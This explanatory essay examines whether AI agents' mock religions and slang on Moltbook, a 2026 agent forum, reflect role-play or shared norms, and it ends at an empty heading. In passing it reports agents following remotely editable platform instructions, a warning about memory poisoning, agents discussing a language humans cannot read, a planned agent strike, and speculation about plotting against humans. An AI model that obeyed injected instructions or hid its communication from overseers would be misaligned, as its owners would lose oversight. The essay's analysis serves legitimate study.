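# Norms and mock religions among AI agents as role-play or genuine coordination

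## What have AI agents invented on public forums?

In 2026, AI agents posting on public websites produced mock religions, rituals, slang and shared writing styles. Most of the evidence comes from Moltbook, an internet forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, and a second record comes from a public wiki. Some observers think the agents adopt norms from one another and keep them. Others think the software is playing characters it learned from human writing, including fiction about machine societies, and that only the text carries over from one run to the next.

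### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of human writing, mostly by having it predict the next word, and then trains it further to behave as a helpful assistant. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, such as fetching a page or posting a comment, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model then writes the next command, and no person has to approve each step.

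An instance is one run of a model. Many instances of the same model can run at once, but they can share information only through what they leave behind, such as files or public posts. Beyond its training, an instance can draw only on its context window, the text it can see while it writes. When that text grows too long, agent software often compresses the older part and loses details. In *Best Of Moltbook*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander found a complaint about this among the site's most popular early posts. An agent writing in Chinese called its constant forgetting embarrassing and said it had registered a second account after losing track of the first.

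A persona is the character that a model's text expresses. Training, the owner's instructions and the preceding text all shape it. Alexander describes an agent whose Indonesian-speaking owner used it to remind the family of prayer times. On Moltbook, it offered an Islamic perspective in reply to a post about switching models, and Alexander thought it had a distinct personality, at least until its context changed. Owners can make a persona last longer by keeping it in a file. *Autoreflection*, a study of Moltbook's more prolific accounts, quotes an agent named eudaemon_0 describing the file SOUL.md as "A file that says who we are".

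### Moltbook

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht built Moltbook with the help of his own agent, which he had named Clawd Clawderberg after Meta's chief executive. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, Schlicht described to the agent a network like Reddit where only agents could post directly, and the two soon had a working prototype. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) describes a site that closely resembles Reddit. Agents post in topic communities called submolts, similar to subreddits, and humans can read the posts. Other agents comment on posts, reply to comments, and vote posts up or down, which helps decide which posts appear at the top of the feed.

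Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, free software by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger that turns a language model into a personal assistant. According to *Moltbook, a social network where AI agents hang together* (Ma, 2026), it can manage calendars, browse the web, read files and send messages for its owner. OpenClaw was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot, and the lobster theme of those names appears in much of what the agents later wrote.

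An agent can join Moltbook after one message from its owner, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026) in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. The message links to a file of instructions, which the agent follows to register, and the owner then confirms ownership with a public tweet. The file also tells the agent to add a recurring task. Whenever at least four hours have passed since its last visit, the agent is to fetch another page of instructions from Moltbook and follow it. The agent can therefore keep returning without a new request from its owner, and whoever runs the site can change the instructions it reads on each visit.

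Counts of Moltbook's population differ widely because some count registrations and others count only accounts that have posted or commented. Willison's screenshot of 30 January shows 32,912 agents. Within days the site claimed 1.5 million, and in June its own counter stood near 2.9 million. De Marzo and colleagues, whose data run to 6 October 2026, found 184,909 agents that had posted or commented, about 12% of the 1.5 million. Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, reports that the security firm Wiz traced the 1.5 million registrations to roughly 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents each.

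Weekly activity peaked near the start at about 124,000 agents, then fell to less than a tenth of that. Most accounts were short-lived. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), a comparison of Moltbook with Reddit, counted tens of thousands of accounts that lasted under two weeks and only hundreds that lasted three months or more. This turnover matters for the dispute because it means a custom can outlive its founders only if newcomers adopt it.

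Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook (Associated Press, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook*, 2026). The site was still running in early October, when De Marzo and colleagues counted roughly 10,000 new posts a day, but only a few tens of agents a day were writing for the first time. Meta also plans a much larger network of its own assistants. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that he wanted billions of the company's Muse agents working together (Yildirim, *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents*, 2026). More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up by then.

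### What the agents made

The best-known invention is Crustafarianism, a mock religion that one person's agent founded within days of the launch. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* describes it as a playful, lobster-themed faith with prophets, verses of scripture and five tenets.

Agents' rituals include set forms of words. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an early study that grouped posts into topics by their wording, found clusters with the keywords "holy completion, infinite context, eternal prompt, amen". The joke depends on technical terms. A completion is the text a model produces, and a prompt is the text it receives. An agent can recite such a formula without believing any doctrine.

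The agents' jargon includes "molt" as a noun for an agent of their own kind. One agent opened a submolt called The Claw Republic and announced it as the "first government & society of molts". The word came from OpenClaw's earlier name, but the agent used it somewhat like a nationality. Other agents discussed inventing a language that humans could not follow.

Agents also share ways of writing. In the submolt m/todayilearned, they open their posts with "TIL", for "today I learned", and report a small discovery, as Reddit users did long before them. Willison quotes a TIL post explaining how an agent had gained remote control of its owner's Android phone. In another, an agent reports that it could not write out how the PlayStation 2's disc protection worked without its output going wrong.

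"TIL" and "molt" can spread without any agent believing anything, and they work better as more agents recognise them. But an agent that really held a tenet should behave differently because of it, perhaps even in work unrelated to Moltbook. Evidence that agents share a format therefore does not by itself show that they share a faith.

### Role-play or coordination

The first public reactions were extreme. Elon Musk spoke of the "very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI might surpass human intelligence. Associated Press (2026) presented his remark alongside reports of people posing as agents on Moltbook. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the events on the site "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently, where "takeoff" means a runaway growth in AI's abilities. Platformer noted that the screenshots he was quoting were fake.

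By late on Friday 30 January, two days after the launch, Karpathy was calling the site "a dumpster fire". He advised people not to run the software on their computers, and wrote that he had tried it only in an isolated environment and "even then I was scared". Landymore's *Alarm Grows as Social Network Entirely for AI Starts Plotting Against Humans* reports that he also conceded he might have been guilty of "overhyping" the site. But in the same post, which Ma quotes, Karpathy maintained that nobody had ever connected so many capable agents (150,000 by his count) through one lasting public "scratchpad", and that the effects of such networks would be hard to foresee as they grew. He wrote that he did not really know whether a coordinated "skynet", the hostile machine network of the *Terminator* films, was on its way.

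On the role-play reading, agents produce the religions, rituals and jargon by playing characters in familiar stories. Language models are trained on a great deal of Reddit and science fiction, so a machine cult or a robot uprising is among the likelier things for a model to write when it is placed on a site that looks like Reddit and told that it is an AI among AIs. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, told NPR's *Moltbook is the newest social media platform* (2026) that the agents "know how to act like a crazy AI on Reddit". He had earlier described Moltbook as a "shared fictional context" for many AIs, which would produce coordinated storylines and make it hard to tell real activity from role-playing. Willison said that the bots "just play out science fiction scenarios they have seen in their training data". Marek Kowalkiewicz, a professor of digital economy who sent a bot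 to the site, found the results dull and saw the joke religions as only AI systems pretending to socialise. On this view, a character ends when its instance ends, and a later instance picks up the story because the text is there to be continued.

On the coordination reading, agents take up shared norms from one another, and these norms persist across instances and guide behaviour. The technologist Azeem Azhar, quoted by DW, argued that thousands of interacting agents produce things that go beyond the programming of any one of them: "moderation norms crystallize, identities persist across different threads", and "None of this was scripted." An essay in Engelsberg Ideas, *Moltbook’s new society*, also treats the agents as socialising with one another and no longer merely imitating human expression. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, reports that they converged on norms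 specific to each community and objected in words when others broke them, even across community boundaries. A supporter of this reading can accept that each instance forgets, because an agent that reads the forum and its own memory files might pick up norms much as new employees pick up an office's customs after the people who started them have left.

The disagreement does not depend on whether the agents are conscious, and role-play and coordination can both fit some posts. Alexander thought from the start that Moltbook straddled the line between "AIs imitating a social network" and "AIs actually having a social network". He had sent his own agent there, and its comments resembled the others, which persuaded him that the posts were not trivially made up. However, either an agent playing a part or one following a norm could have written them.

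### Outside direction and copying

Besides role-play and genuine coordination, outside direction by the agents' owners or the platform may explain what agents post. An owner can give an agent a personality, suggest a topic, or dictate a post word for word. Some people also post directly while posing as agents. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) describes Moltbook as a network of agents that human users "configure and steer", and all the owners interviewed for the paper had supplied some guidance or source material. The platform can also influence agents through the instructions it asks them to fetch.

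The other is copying, which here means choosing an option because it is visible in what others wrote. An agent can copy without agreement, belief or any expectation about what others will do. For example, an agent that opens m/todayilearned and sees posts beginning "TIL" may begin its own that way simply because the pattern is in its context window.

The four accounts explain the same post differently. Suppose an agent ends a message with the Crustafarian "amen". It may be drawing on the many prayers and stories about machine cults in its training data (role-play), or its owner may have told it to play a believer (outside direction). It may be repeating the word because the last ten messages in the thread ended with it (copying). Or it may have learned that members of this group end their messages this way and expect one another to do so (coordination). In that case, a fresh instance of the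 same agent, started the next day with its memory files, should still do it and might object to a member who did not.

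## What separates a shared norm from role-play?

Whether an agent that writes "amen" is following a norm depends partly on what a norm is. Philosophers have given fairly exact accounts of convention, social norms and make-believe among people, and with some care we can apply them to software.

### Conventions

The standard account of convention comes from the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention*. Lewis started from coordination problems, in which people benefit from fitting their choices together and can do so in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to meet for dinner at either Luigi's or Fabio's. They like the restaurants equally, and each gets a payoff of 1 if they meet and 0 if they do not.

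| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A goes to Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose A thinks B will go to Luigi's with probability p. A then expects a payoff of p at Luigi's and 1 − p at Fabio's, so A should choose Luigi's whenever p is above one half. B faces the same choice. Neither restaurant is better, but if A and B met at Luigi's last week, each has some reason to expect the other there again. After several such dinners p is close to 1, and meeting at Luigi's is a strict Nash equilibrium, which means that either of them would be worse off going elsewhere alone.

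For Lewis, a regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects the others to conform, and everyone prefers general conformity as long as all but one conform. The members must also have roughly the same preferences about the outcomes, and there must be an alternative they would have preferred in the same way if the others had followed it instead. All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis's final version allows occasional exceptions. Driving on the right is a convention in the United States, but eating is not. The agents' word "molt" might qualify, since another name would have worked as well and each agent has a reason to use the one its readers will recognise.

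Some later philosophers thought that Lewis expected too much of the participants. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose religion teaches that its language is the only possible one. He argued that its members still speak the language by convention, although they know of no alternative. Ruth Millikan went further and did not require participants to reason at all. For her, a convention is a pattern that people reproduce largely because there is a precedent for it. People reproduce a pattern when what they do would have been different if the earlier instance had been different. People also learn from their parents to open a stuck jar by putting it in hot water, but they keep doing it because it works, so it is not a convention.

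The choice of definition affects what counts as evidence about Moltbook. If agents begin posts with "TIL" only because the posts above do, they may already have a convention in Millikan's sense, but not in Lewis's, because their behaviour doesn't depend on expectations about one another. The coordination reading requires something closer to Lewis's definition, since on that reading the agents have adopted norms and not merely repeated earlier posts.

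### Social norms

People can share a convention without thinking that anyone ought to follow it. By contrast, in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, Cristina Bicchieri (2006) defines a rule as a social norm in a group if enough members know that it applies to a certain kind of situation and prefer to follow it if they believe both that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to. For some people, the second belief includes the belief that others may punish them if they do not.

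For a practice to be a social norm, people's preference for following it has to be conditional on what others do and expect. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and expect one another to, but they would wear them anyway because it is cold. Bicchieri calls this a collective habit. The miniskirt was a fashion, because most of the women who adopted it in the 1960s would not have worn it without the sense that it was "in". But they did not usually feel that others expected them to wear it, so it was not a social norm either.

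Social norms also deal with a different kind of problem from Lewis's. Suppose two people must each decide whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, but if only one cooperates, that person gets 0 and the other gets 4. Someone who cares only about these payoffs does better by not cooperating, whatever the other person does. Someone who follows a norm of cooperation, and believes that the other person follows it and expects the same in return, would rather cooperate than take the 4. Two such people face a coordination problem, because they both like mutual cooperation best and mutual refusal second best. If one of them discovers that the other is not following the norm, that person's preferences go back to matching the original payoffs.

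An agent gives up nothing by using the word "molt", so the usage is at most a convention. A rule against advertising on the forum could be a social norm, because each owner might gain if only their own agent broke it. *MoltNet* reports that agents object in words when others break a community's rules, which is some evidence of the expectations Bicchieri describes. Taken alone, it is weak evidence, because Reddit is full of people telling others off for breaking the rules, and a model could imitate them without adjusting its own behaviour to what others expect.

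### Belief without consciousness

These definitions refer to beliefs and preferences, but Bicchieri does not require anyone to be aware of a belief or to deliberate about a norm, so the definitions do not exclude language models from the start. She draws on a philosophical tradition that treats beliefs and desires as dispositions to act in certain ways in the right circumstances. Her example is a man who tells the truth automatically. When asked whether he would continue if he found that people systematically lie, he realises that he would not. His honesty had always depended on other people's honesty, though he had never had that thought.

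An agent can have a belief in a similarly functional sense. To believe that other agents say "molt", it must be in a state that arose from evidence that they do, would change if the evidence changed, and guides what the agent does in a range of situations. An agent that declares "we all say molt here" and then writes "bot" in its next three comments probably does not have the belief. The state could be in the model's context window, or partly in a memory file that the agent reads before it acts.

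### Make-believe and invented religions

When people pretend together, they usually follow norms, although the role-play reading treats playing a character as an alternative to following a norm. The philosopher Kendall Walton built a theory of fiction on this point in 1990, and *Common Belief and Make-believe* (Semeijn, 2023) explains it with a children's game. Gregory and Eric decide that the tree stumps in a garden are bears, so wherever there is a stump, they are to imagine a bear. Walton calls the stumps props and the rule a principle of generation, and holds that something is true in the game if the players are supposed to imagine it.

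Players can be wrong about their own game. If boys pretend that stumps are bears, a stump they haven't noticed behind a bush is also a bear in the game. Semeijn adds ducklings that the boys must protect by touching every bear to paralyse it. The boys miss the hidden stump, congratulate each other and go home, and on Walton's theory a bear has killed the ducklings in the game. Many people find this odd, so Semeijn explores a version in which a stump counts only if the players commonly believe that it is there. What is true in the game then depends on what the players believe about each other's beliefs, as conventions do for Lewis.

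The boys' rule that stumps count as bears could easily be a convention. They could have chosen trolls instead, and each boy wants to treat the stumps as bears as long as the other does. Yet neither thinks a stump is a bear. Role-play can therefore involve shared norms, and a group can follow a rule strictly while believing none of the story.

Crustafarianism has rules that could work this way. According to Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, the first 64 agents to join became its 64 Prophets, and prophets may write verses of scripture. If the agents share this rule and the 65th member claims to be a prophet, the others should treat the claim as a mistake, even if the whole religion is a joke to them. If each agent just writes something prophetic whenever the subject comes up, they may be giving separate performances that look alike rather than playing a common game.

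People can also come to believe in something they began as a pretense. Carole Cusack, a scholar of religion, studied what she calls invented religions. *Invented Religions* (2014), a review of her book, quotes her description of them as "advertised as fictional from the start". In an interview for the Religious Studies Project's *Invented Religions* (2012), Cusack says Greg Hill and Kerry Thornley made up Discordianism over a few nights in a bowling alley. They founded it in 1957 as a parody of religion, with the Greek goddess of discord as its deity. By the mid-1970s, both had come to believe in it. Cusack says that they "gradually became auto-converted". A passage of hers quoted in The Revealer's *Inventing My Religion* suggests that founders may become convinced through their religion's success and through contact with like-minded people.

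How an invented religion began is a poor guide to what its members later believe. Two college students founded the Church of All Worlds in 1962, basing it on Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*. They were serious from the beginning, although Heinlein was not religious and never believed any of it. The Church of the Flying Spaghetti Monster started as Bobby Henderson's satire of intelligent design. Its followers have mostly kept up the parody, though they have started their own branches and wear pasta strainers as religious headgear.

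Given this history, the coordination reading can't be ruled out just because the agents' religions are jokes. But the history isn't evidence that the agents have gone through anything similar. Hill and Thornley had nearly two decades of continuous memory in which to change their minds, while an agent would need some way to carry its commitments from one instance to the next.

### Causes and effects outside the fiction

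At the end of Moltbook's first weekend, Alexander proposed judging what was real by whether posts had real causes and effects, without deciding whether agents are conscious. Suppose an agent complains that it hates working on its owner's cryptocurrency site. The complaint has a real cause if the agent is working on such a site and is more likely to complain when the project has many bugs or the owner keeps changing the requirements. The next day, the owner tells the agent to make money and suggests either another cryptocurrency site or an online shop. If the earlier trouble makes the agent more likely to choose the shop, Alexander thinks it natural to say that the cryptocurrency project annoyed it.

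His example of a real effect is a Moltbook religion with the rule "No tool calls on the Sabbath". The rule would have a real effect if agents also stopped using tools for a day in their ordinary work, delaying a project for a programmer who had sent an agent to the site for fun. Keeping the Sabbath in this way would be a strong candidate for a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, because the agent would lose a day's progress on whatever its owner wanted.

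This approach removes much of the contrast between real and pretend. Alexander imagines a man who plays a barbarian warlord at a Renaissance fair so faithfully that he recruits a horde, robs the local bank and overthrows the mayor. By then it hardly matters whether he is still playing. Alexander also mentions the pseudonymous writer Janus's theory that everything a language model does is a kind of pretence. A chatbot may only be playing a helpful assistant, but a user who asks it for a pasta recipe still gets one.

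In February, Alexander judged Moltbook "not too real yet". The agents founded religions, movements and projects all the time but rarely continued them, and most never gained a supporter besides their founder. He blamed the limits of the models. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, could complete tasks that take a person four hours only about half the time. Three agents had planned a strike for 1 March, and Alexander said that even a small strike would change his mind somewhat. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so their limits are a weaker reason to expect agents to give up.

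A good objection to Alexander's approach is that a role and a real commitment can produce the same behaviour for a long time, then diverge when the stakes rise. Most people who play barbarians would stop well before the bank. Alexander comes close to making this objection himself. He thought that if the agents became more competent, their pretended plotting against humans would turn into real plotting, but he left open the possibility that they would "take a step back", say that it had been fun, and decline to go further. In that case, the effects observed until then would have been a poor guide to what the agents would do next.

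The objection shows that a list of past effects is not enough, but we still don't need to look for an inner feeling. If circumstances changed, someone who is committed would act differently from someone who is only playing, and Bicchieri's account of belief is about this kind of difference. An experimenter could test for it by giving a Sabbath-keeping agent an urgent deadline. One lapse would not prove much, since devout people also make exceptions in emergencies. But an agent that dropped the rule at any slight inconvenience would not be very committed to it.

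Real effects are also weak evidence of where a behaviour came from. If an owner had written "use no tools on Saturdays" into an agent's instructions, the project would be delayed just the same, though no norm would have passed between agents. Alexander accepts this, saying that if people dictate exactly what the agents do, the result is "just order execution".

### A hundred agents and one odd word

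Suppose a hundred agents on a forum all describe losing their context as being "husked". To find out why, it is more useful to change something about the setup and see whether they keep using the word. Reading the posts one at a time will not reveal the reason. As Platformer noted about Moltbook, it can be impossible to tell from a single post whether a bot wrote it or a person heavily influenced it.

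If the explanation is role-play, each agent finds itself among lobster-themed machines and reaches for an image that suits the story. Several could arrive at "husked" separately, because it suggests an empty shell. (Theories of model personas try to explain why models take up such parts so readily.)

Shared training gives a simpler explanation. Many of the agents may run on the same model, which may just tend to produce the word, so agents that have never interacted can sound as if they share a culture. Alexander wrote in his first post on Astral Codex Ten that most Moltbook agents were the same AI, and wondered why one of them would know tricks that another did not. The LessWrong post *welcome to moltbook* cites Krishnan Rohit's observation that almost everything on the site was the generic material that language models produce when left free to write anything. The post adds that a third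 of the messages were duplicates.

The word might also come from outside direction by the owners or the platform. The last explanation is social transmission, in which agents either copy the word or learn it as a convention from other agents' posts. An experimenter could compare the four explanations by starting fresh agents without memory files and changing one thing at a time. The predictions below assume that only one explanation is at work.

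| Explanation | The posts say "tided" instead of "husked" | A differently trained model reads the original posts | The owner's prompt no longer contains any guidance on style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | "Husked" still appears while the lobster theme remains | Similar images appear, perhaps with another word | Little changes, unless the prompt had assigned the character |
| Shared training | "Husked" still appears | "Husked" becomes rare | "Husked" still appears |
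| Outside direction | "Husked" still appears | "Husked" still appears | "Husked" disappears if the prompt was its source |
| Social transmission | Agents write "tided" | "Husked" still appears | "Husked" still appears |

Changing the posts is the most informative of these trials. It tests Millikan's condition for reproducing a pattern, which is that if the earlier instances had been different, the later ones would have differed in the same way. Because an agent on Moltbook reads both the posts and the platform's instructions, the experimenter would have to change them one at a time.

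Actual cases will often mix role-play with a shared norm. An agent playing a lobster citizen may pick up the other citizens' vocabulary as part of the performance, and would then switch to "tided" along with everyone else. The switch would show that the word had come from the page, but the agent could still be playing a role. An arbitrary word is better evidence of transmission than one that fits the theme. Many agents could think of "husked" separately because it suits the lobster story, but if they all said that they had been "Tuesdayed", neither the story nor chance would plausibly explain it, although a shared model or a shared instruction still could.

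A further trial could distinguish simple copying from convention. The experimenter shows a fresh agent a page full of posts that say "husked" and a credible notice that the members now say "tided" and no longer understand the old word. An agent that repeats the most common word on the page will write "husked", while one that uses a word because others do will switch to "tided". To show a social norm, the experimenter would also have to find that an agent's behaviour depends on whether it thinks the others expect it to follow the rule. One way to test this is to tell some agents that nobody minds which word they use.

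### Sincerity and transmission

These trials would show how a word or custom spreads, but not whether the agents mean it. New readers might all switch to "tided" and still only be following a shared rule inside a game, like the boys with the stumps. Or they might treat the loss of context as a serious matter and save their notes before every long task. If training had given a hundred isolated agents that same habit, the concern would be real in the functional sense, but the habit would no more be a social norm than wearing a coat in Pittsburgh, because the agents would not have learned it from one another.

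Whether an agent sincerely holds a norm and whether the norm is transmitted between agents are separate questions that need different evidence. Judging sincerity requires seeing what the agent does away from the forum, and what it does when acting on its words means giving something up. Judging transmission requires seeing what it does when it reads different text.

During Moltbook's first weekend, the agent eudaemon_0 began to write constantly about *ikhlas* and *riya*, Islamic terms for sincerity and for doing good in order to be seen. It had apparently taken them from AI-Noon, the agent that reminded its owner's family of prayer times. Transmission is the most likely explanation, since Alexander knew of no other agent that had made a borrowed idea so central to its own outlook. But he suspected that the cause was a messaging app, built by eudaemon_0's owner, that kept AI-Noon's messages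 permanently in eudaemon_0's prompt. If so, eudaemon_0 may have kept writing about sincerity simply because the word was always in its prompt.

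## How can a convention outlast agents that forget it?

Most of what an agent reads on Moltbook leaves its context window when the session ends. The agent can still come across a word again the next day, in its own files or on the forum. The agent eudaemon_0 apparently had its borrowed word in every prompt, so it never needed to remember the word.

### One word over three days

Suppose an OpenClaw agent visits Moltbook on a Monday in February 2026. At its scheduled check-in, it fetches the platform's instructions and opens the feed, where another agent complains of being "husked" halfway through a coding job. The word is now in the first agent's context window. The agent replies that it was husked last night too, which puts a second copy of the word on Moltbook's server. None of this changes the model's weights, the numbers set in training that every agent running the model shares.

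Then the session ends, and the next instance can't see the old context window. Both posts are still on Moltbook. The owner's computer may hold a transcript, but it has no effect unless a later instance reads it. If the agent wrote itself a note, such as "got husked during the refactor, save progress earlier", the note survives too.

On Tuesday, a new instance begins by reading its files. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* (2026), a template of default instructions from three weeks before Moltbook opened, has the agent read SOUL.md, which describes its character, then USER.md, which describes its owner, and then its daily notes for today and yesterday. In a direct chat with its owner, it also reads MEMORY.md, its long-term memory. If Monday's note contains "husked", the word is back in the context window before the agent opens the forum. Otherwise, the agent sees it only if the feed still shows a post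 that uses it.

By Wednesday, Monday's note is too old for the agent to read at startup. The files it does read then contain the word only if the agent wrote it in another note on Tuesday or copied Monday's note into MEMORY.md.

By April, OpenClaw ran check-ins in the agent's main session by default, with the earlier conversation included, and offered a fresh session as an option. An agent could therefore still have the morning's posts in its context window when it visited again that afternoon. But check-ins alone did not keep a session from expiring.

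The word can last even if no agent writes a note. Suppose each use of "husked" leads on average to 0.8 further uses before it drops out of view. A hundred uses then lead to 80, then 64, and after ten rounds only about 11 remain. If the average stays at one or above, the word can continue indefinitely, even though every instance that uses it may be seeing it for the first time. Notes raise the average because an agent with a note can use the word on a day when nobody else does.

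### What Moltbook agents remember

Researchers disagree about whether Moltbook's agents have any memory of their own. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) says that they have no persistent memory across sessions. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) says that Moltbook has memory at the level of the individual agent and that three earlier agent societies lacked it.

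OpenClaw's documentation mostly supports Li and colleagues. OpenClaw's *Memory* (2026), dated 16 days before Moltbook opened, already describes the daily notes and MEMORY.md, so an ordinary OpenClaw agent had a way to remember things across sessions when it joined. Moltbook's first instructions relied on this. The copy that Willison published includes a step in which the agent updates the time of its last visit "in memory".

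Zerhoudi and colleagues are right in a narrower sense. The model keeps nothing from a session unless the agent or its software saves it, and the recurring task in Moltbook's instructions required the agent to save only a time. We also can't tell from the documentation how often agents saved anything they had read on the forum. An agent might save details of a coding job but nothing about the lobster jokes. Owners could also change the default files or use other software.

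Li and colleagues conclude that Moltbook lacks a memory shared by the whole community, as distinct from agents' private memory. They tracked phrases of one to five words and found that new ones kept appearing and old ones dropping out of use well after the early rush had ended. Storing old posts was evidently not enough to keep their wording in use. However, the count includes every phrase that appeared at least twice, so it mixes passing topics with customs and provides little evidence about any one convention.

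OpenClaw has since become more selective about what enters long-term memory. In January, Fortune (2026) carried a warning that harmless-looking fragments from untrusted sources could enter an agent's memory and later combine into working instructions. A forum can teach an agent a lasting custom by the same route. As a defence, according to OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*, the software labels each memory with its origin, and its automatic process for updating MEMORY.md excludes text from the web and anything from a scheduled check-in.

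Under these rules, an agent that picks up "husked" on Moltbook can still write it in a daily note and find it later by searching. The note should not reach MEMORY.md automatically, though the owner can ask the agent to remember the word. This defence depends on tools reporting that their output came from the network, and OpenClaw acknowledges that some do not.

### Four carriers

Whatever preserves a convention between instances is its carrier. Moltbook's agents have four, and they differ in who controls them.

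| Carrier | Who can change it | How long it lasts | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The model's developer | Until the owner switches to another model | Role-play or shared training |
| Private files | The agent and its owner | Until someone edits or deletes them | Coordination, if the agent recorded a rule it had learned from others |
| Platform instructions | Whoever runs the site | Until the next edit | Outside direction |
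| Public text | Any agent that can post, and whoever runs the site | As long as the site keeps it, though old posts drop out of view | Copying or coordination |

The shared-training explanation for "husked" relies on the models' weights. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026), a study of agents that improvised a shared medium on a public wiki, also names shared training as a rival explanation to genuine coordination. But weights can't contain a custom that is newer than the training data. A model trained before January 2026 may be able to write a machine prayer, but it can't have learned the names of Crustafarianism's 64 Prophets in training, so an agent that gets those names right must have found them somewhere else.

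The meaning of a line in an agent's private files depends on who wrote it and why. If the owner wrote "you are a devout Crustafarian" in SOUL.md, the owner directed the agent's devotion. If the agent added the line after weeks of reading what fellow believers wrote, the coordination reading looks more plausible. Yet the agent might have been keeping notes on a character it was playing, as an actor might between performances. A role can therefore continue from one instance to the next, so the role-play reading goes too far if it holds that a character always ends with its instance.

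A phrase could become common among agents because it appears in the platform's instructions, without any agent learning it from another. Moltbook's instruction file encouraged agents to "be the friend who shows up", according to Zerhoudi and colleagues. If many agents began using that phrase, the file would be the first place to look for its source. The operator can also change how often agents return. On 5 February, Moltbook cut the interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes, which raised the possible number of visits from six a day to 48. Other edits to the instructions changed what agents posted, sometimes overnight.

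Owners also have some control over this carrier. OpenClaw originally kept an agent's recurring tasks in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, and Moltbook asked agents to add its own task there. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, the software has retired the file and turned these check-ins into ordinary scheduled jobs. If an owner deletes the job, the agent also stops receiving the instructions that the job fetched.

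Of the four, only public text lets a newcomer with empty files and a different model learn a custom from other agents. It is also the easiest to change, since each new post alters what the next visitor sees.

A custom may persist in several places at once, such as an agent's memory files and the public feed, so finding it in one does not rule out the others. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) points out that experimenters can read and edit an agent's memory files, then rerun events without them. If an agent stops writing "amen" when its files are emptied, the habit depended on them. If it stops only when the prayers are removed from the feed, the habit depended on the public text.

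### Stigmergy

Social insects also coordinate through what they leave behind. For example, an ant that has found food lays a chemical trail on its way home, and other ants follow and strengthen it. Biologists call this stigmergy. *Stigmergic optimal transport* (Krishnan and Mahadevan, 2026) traces the word to the Greek for "mark" and "work", and describes the environment as a memory distributed among the insects.

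*Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) sets out the theorist Francis Heylighen's general account of stigmergy. An agent's action leaves a trace, the trace persists in a medium, and a stimulation rule links the trace to what agents do next. On Moltbook, the medium is the site and a trace might be a post. The rule could be a habit from training, an instruction or a norm that leads agents who read the post to respond in a certain way.

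Biologists also distinguish two kinds of stigmergy. In the first, unfinished work prompts more work, as when termites add to a half-built column. An incomplete book of scripture could similarly prompt another verse. In the second, a separate signal carries the information, like the ants' trail. Upvotes resemble this kind, since they help determine which posts the next agent will see.

Language models can coordinate like this without being told that other agents are present. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared note store, which the instructions described to each agent as its own. Two of the agents needed each other's results. In one run, one had to add the digits of 861298 and the other the digits of 659838, and both had to report the product of the two sums, though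 neither could see the other's number. Each saved its own sum, checked the store again, found the other sum and submitted 34 × 39 = 1,326.

The researchers built the experiment twice, independently. With a shared store, both agents got the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other. When each agent had a private store with the same commands, they never both did. The result also depended on one sentence in the instructions, "check your workspace again before submitting". Agents running GPT-6 Astra read each other's entries in all 50 runs with that sentence, but in only one of 50 without it.

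Moltbook's recurring task serves a similar purpose by bringing agents back to look at what others have left. But the experiment only partly models a lasting custom. Each agent could see its own earlier steps throughout a run, no new instance had to take over from an old one, and the task supplied the labels under which the two partners saved their sums.

An agent can also read a trace without following it. Two agents with unrelated tasks happened to save their answers under the same name, so one of them read back the other's answer, 77. It noted that the number was wrong and submitted its own correct answer, 52.

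Stigmergy therefore explains how a group can coordinate with little or no individual memory, but a group can coordinate this way without having norms. Ants, for example, follow a trail without expecting one another to follow it or objecting when one wanders off.

### From the forum into the weights

Public text might also reach a model's weights, though slowly. Agents write posts, a developer collects them from the web, and the next model is trained on them. An agent running that model could then know a Moltbook custom before its first visit to the site, without any notes.

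Training on agents' posts remains a proposed way for a convention to persist. Zerhoudi and colleagues released a public dataset of 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments, which a developer could easily train on. But its release does not show that anyone has done so, or that a model learned a custom from it. A developer might filter the posts out, and a rare word could have little effect on a model trained on trillions of others.

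To test the idea, researchers could take two similar models, train only one of them on the posts, and run both without web access or memory files. An obscure word that agents coined on the forum would be a better test than Crustafarianism, which a model could also learn about from news coverage. Even then, a model might know a custom without following it, as many people can describe the rules of a religion they have never practised.

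If the route does work, the role-play and coordination readings will become harder to separate. Future models would learn about machine societies partly from human fiction and partly from earlier agents' Moltbook posts. An agent playing a familiar character could then be passing on a custom that other agents started.

### Continuity beyond the text

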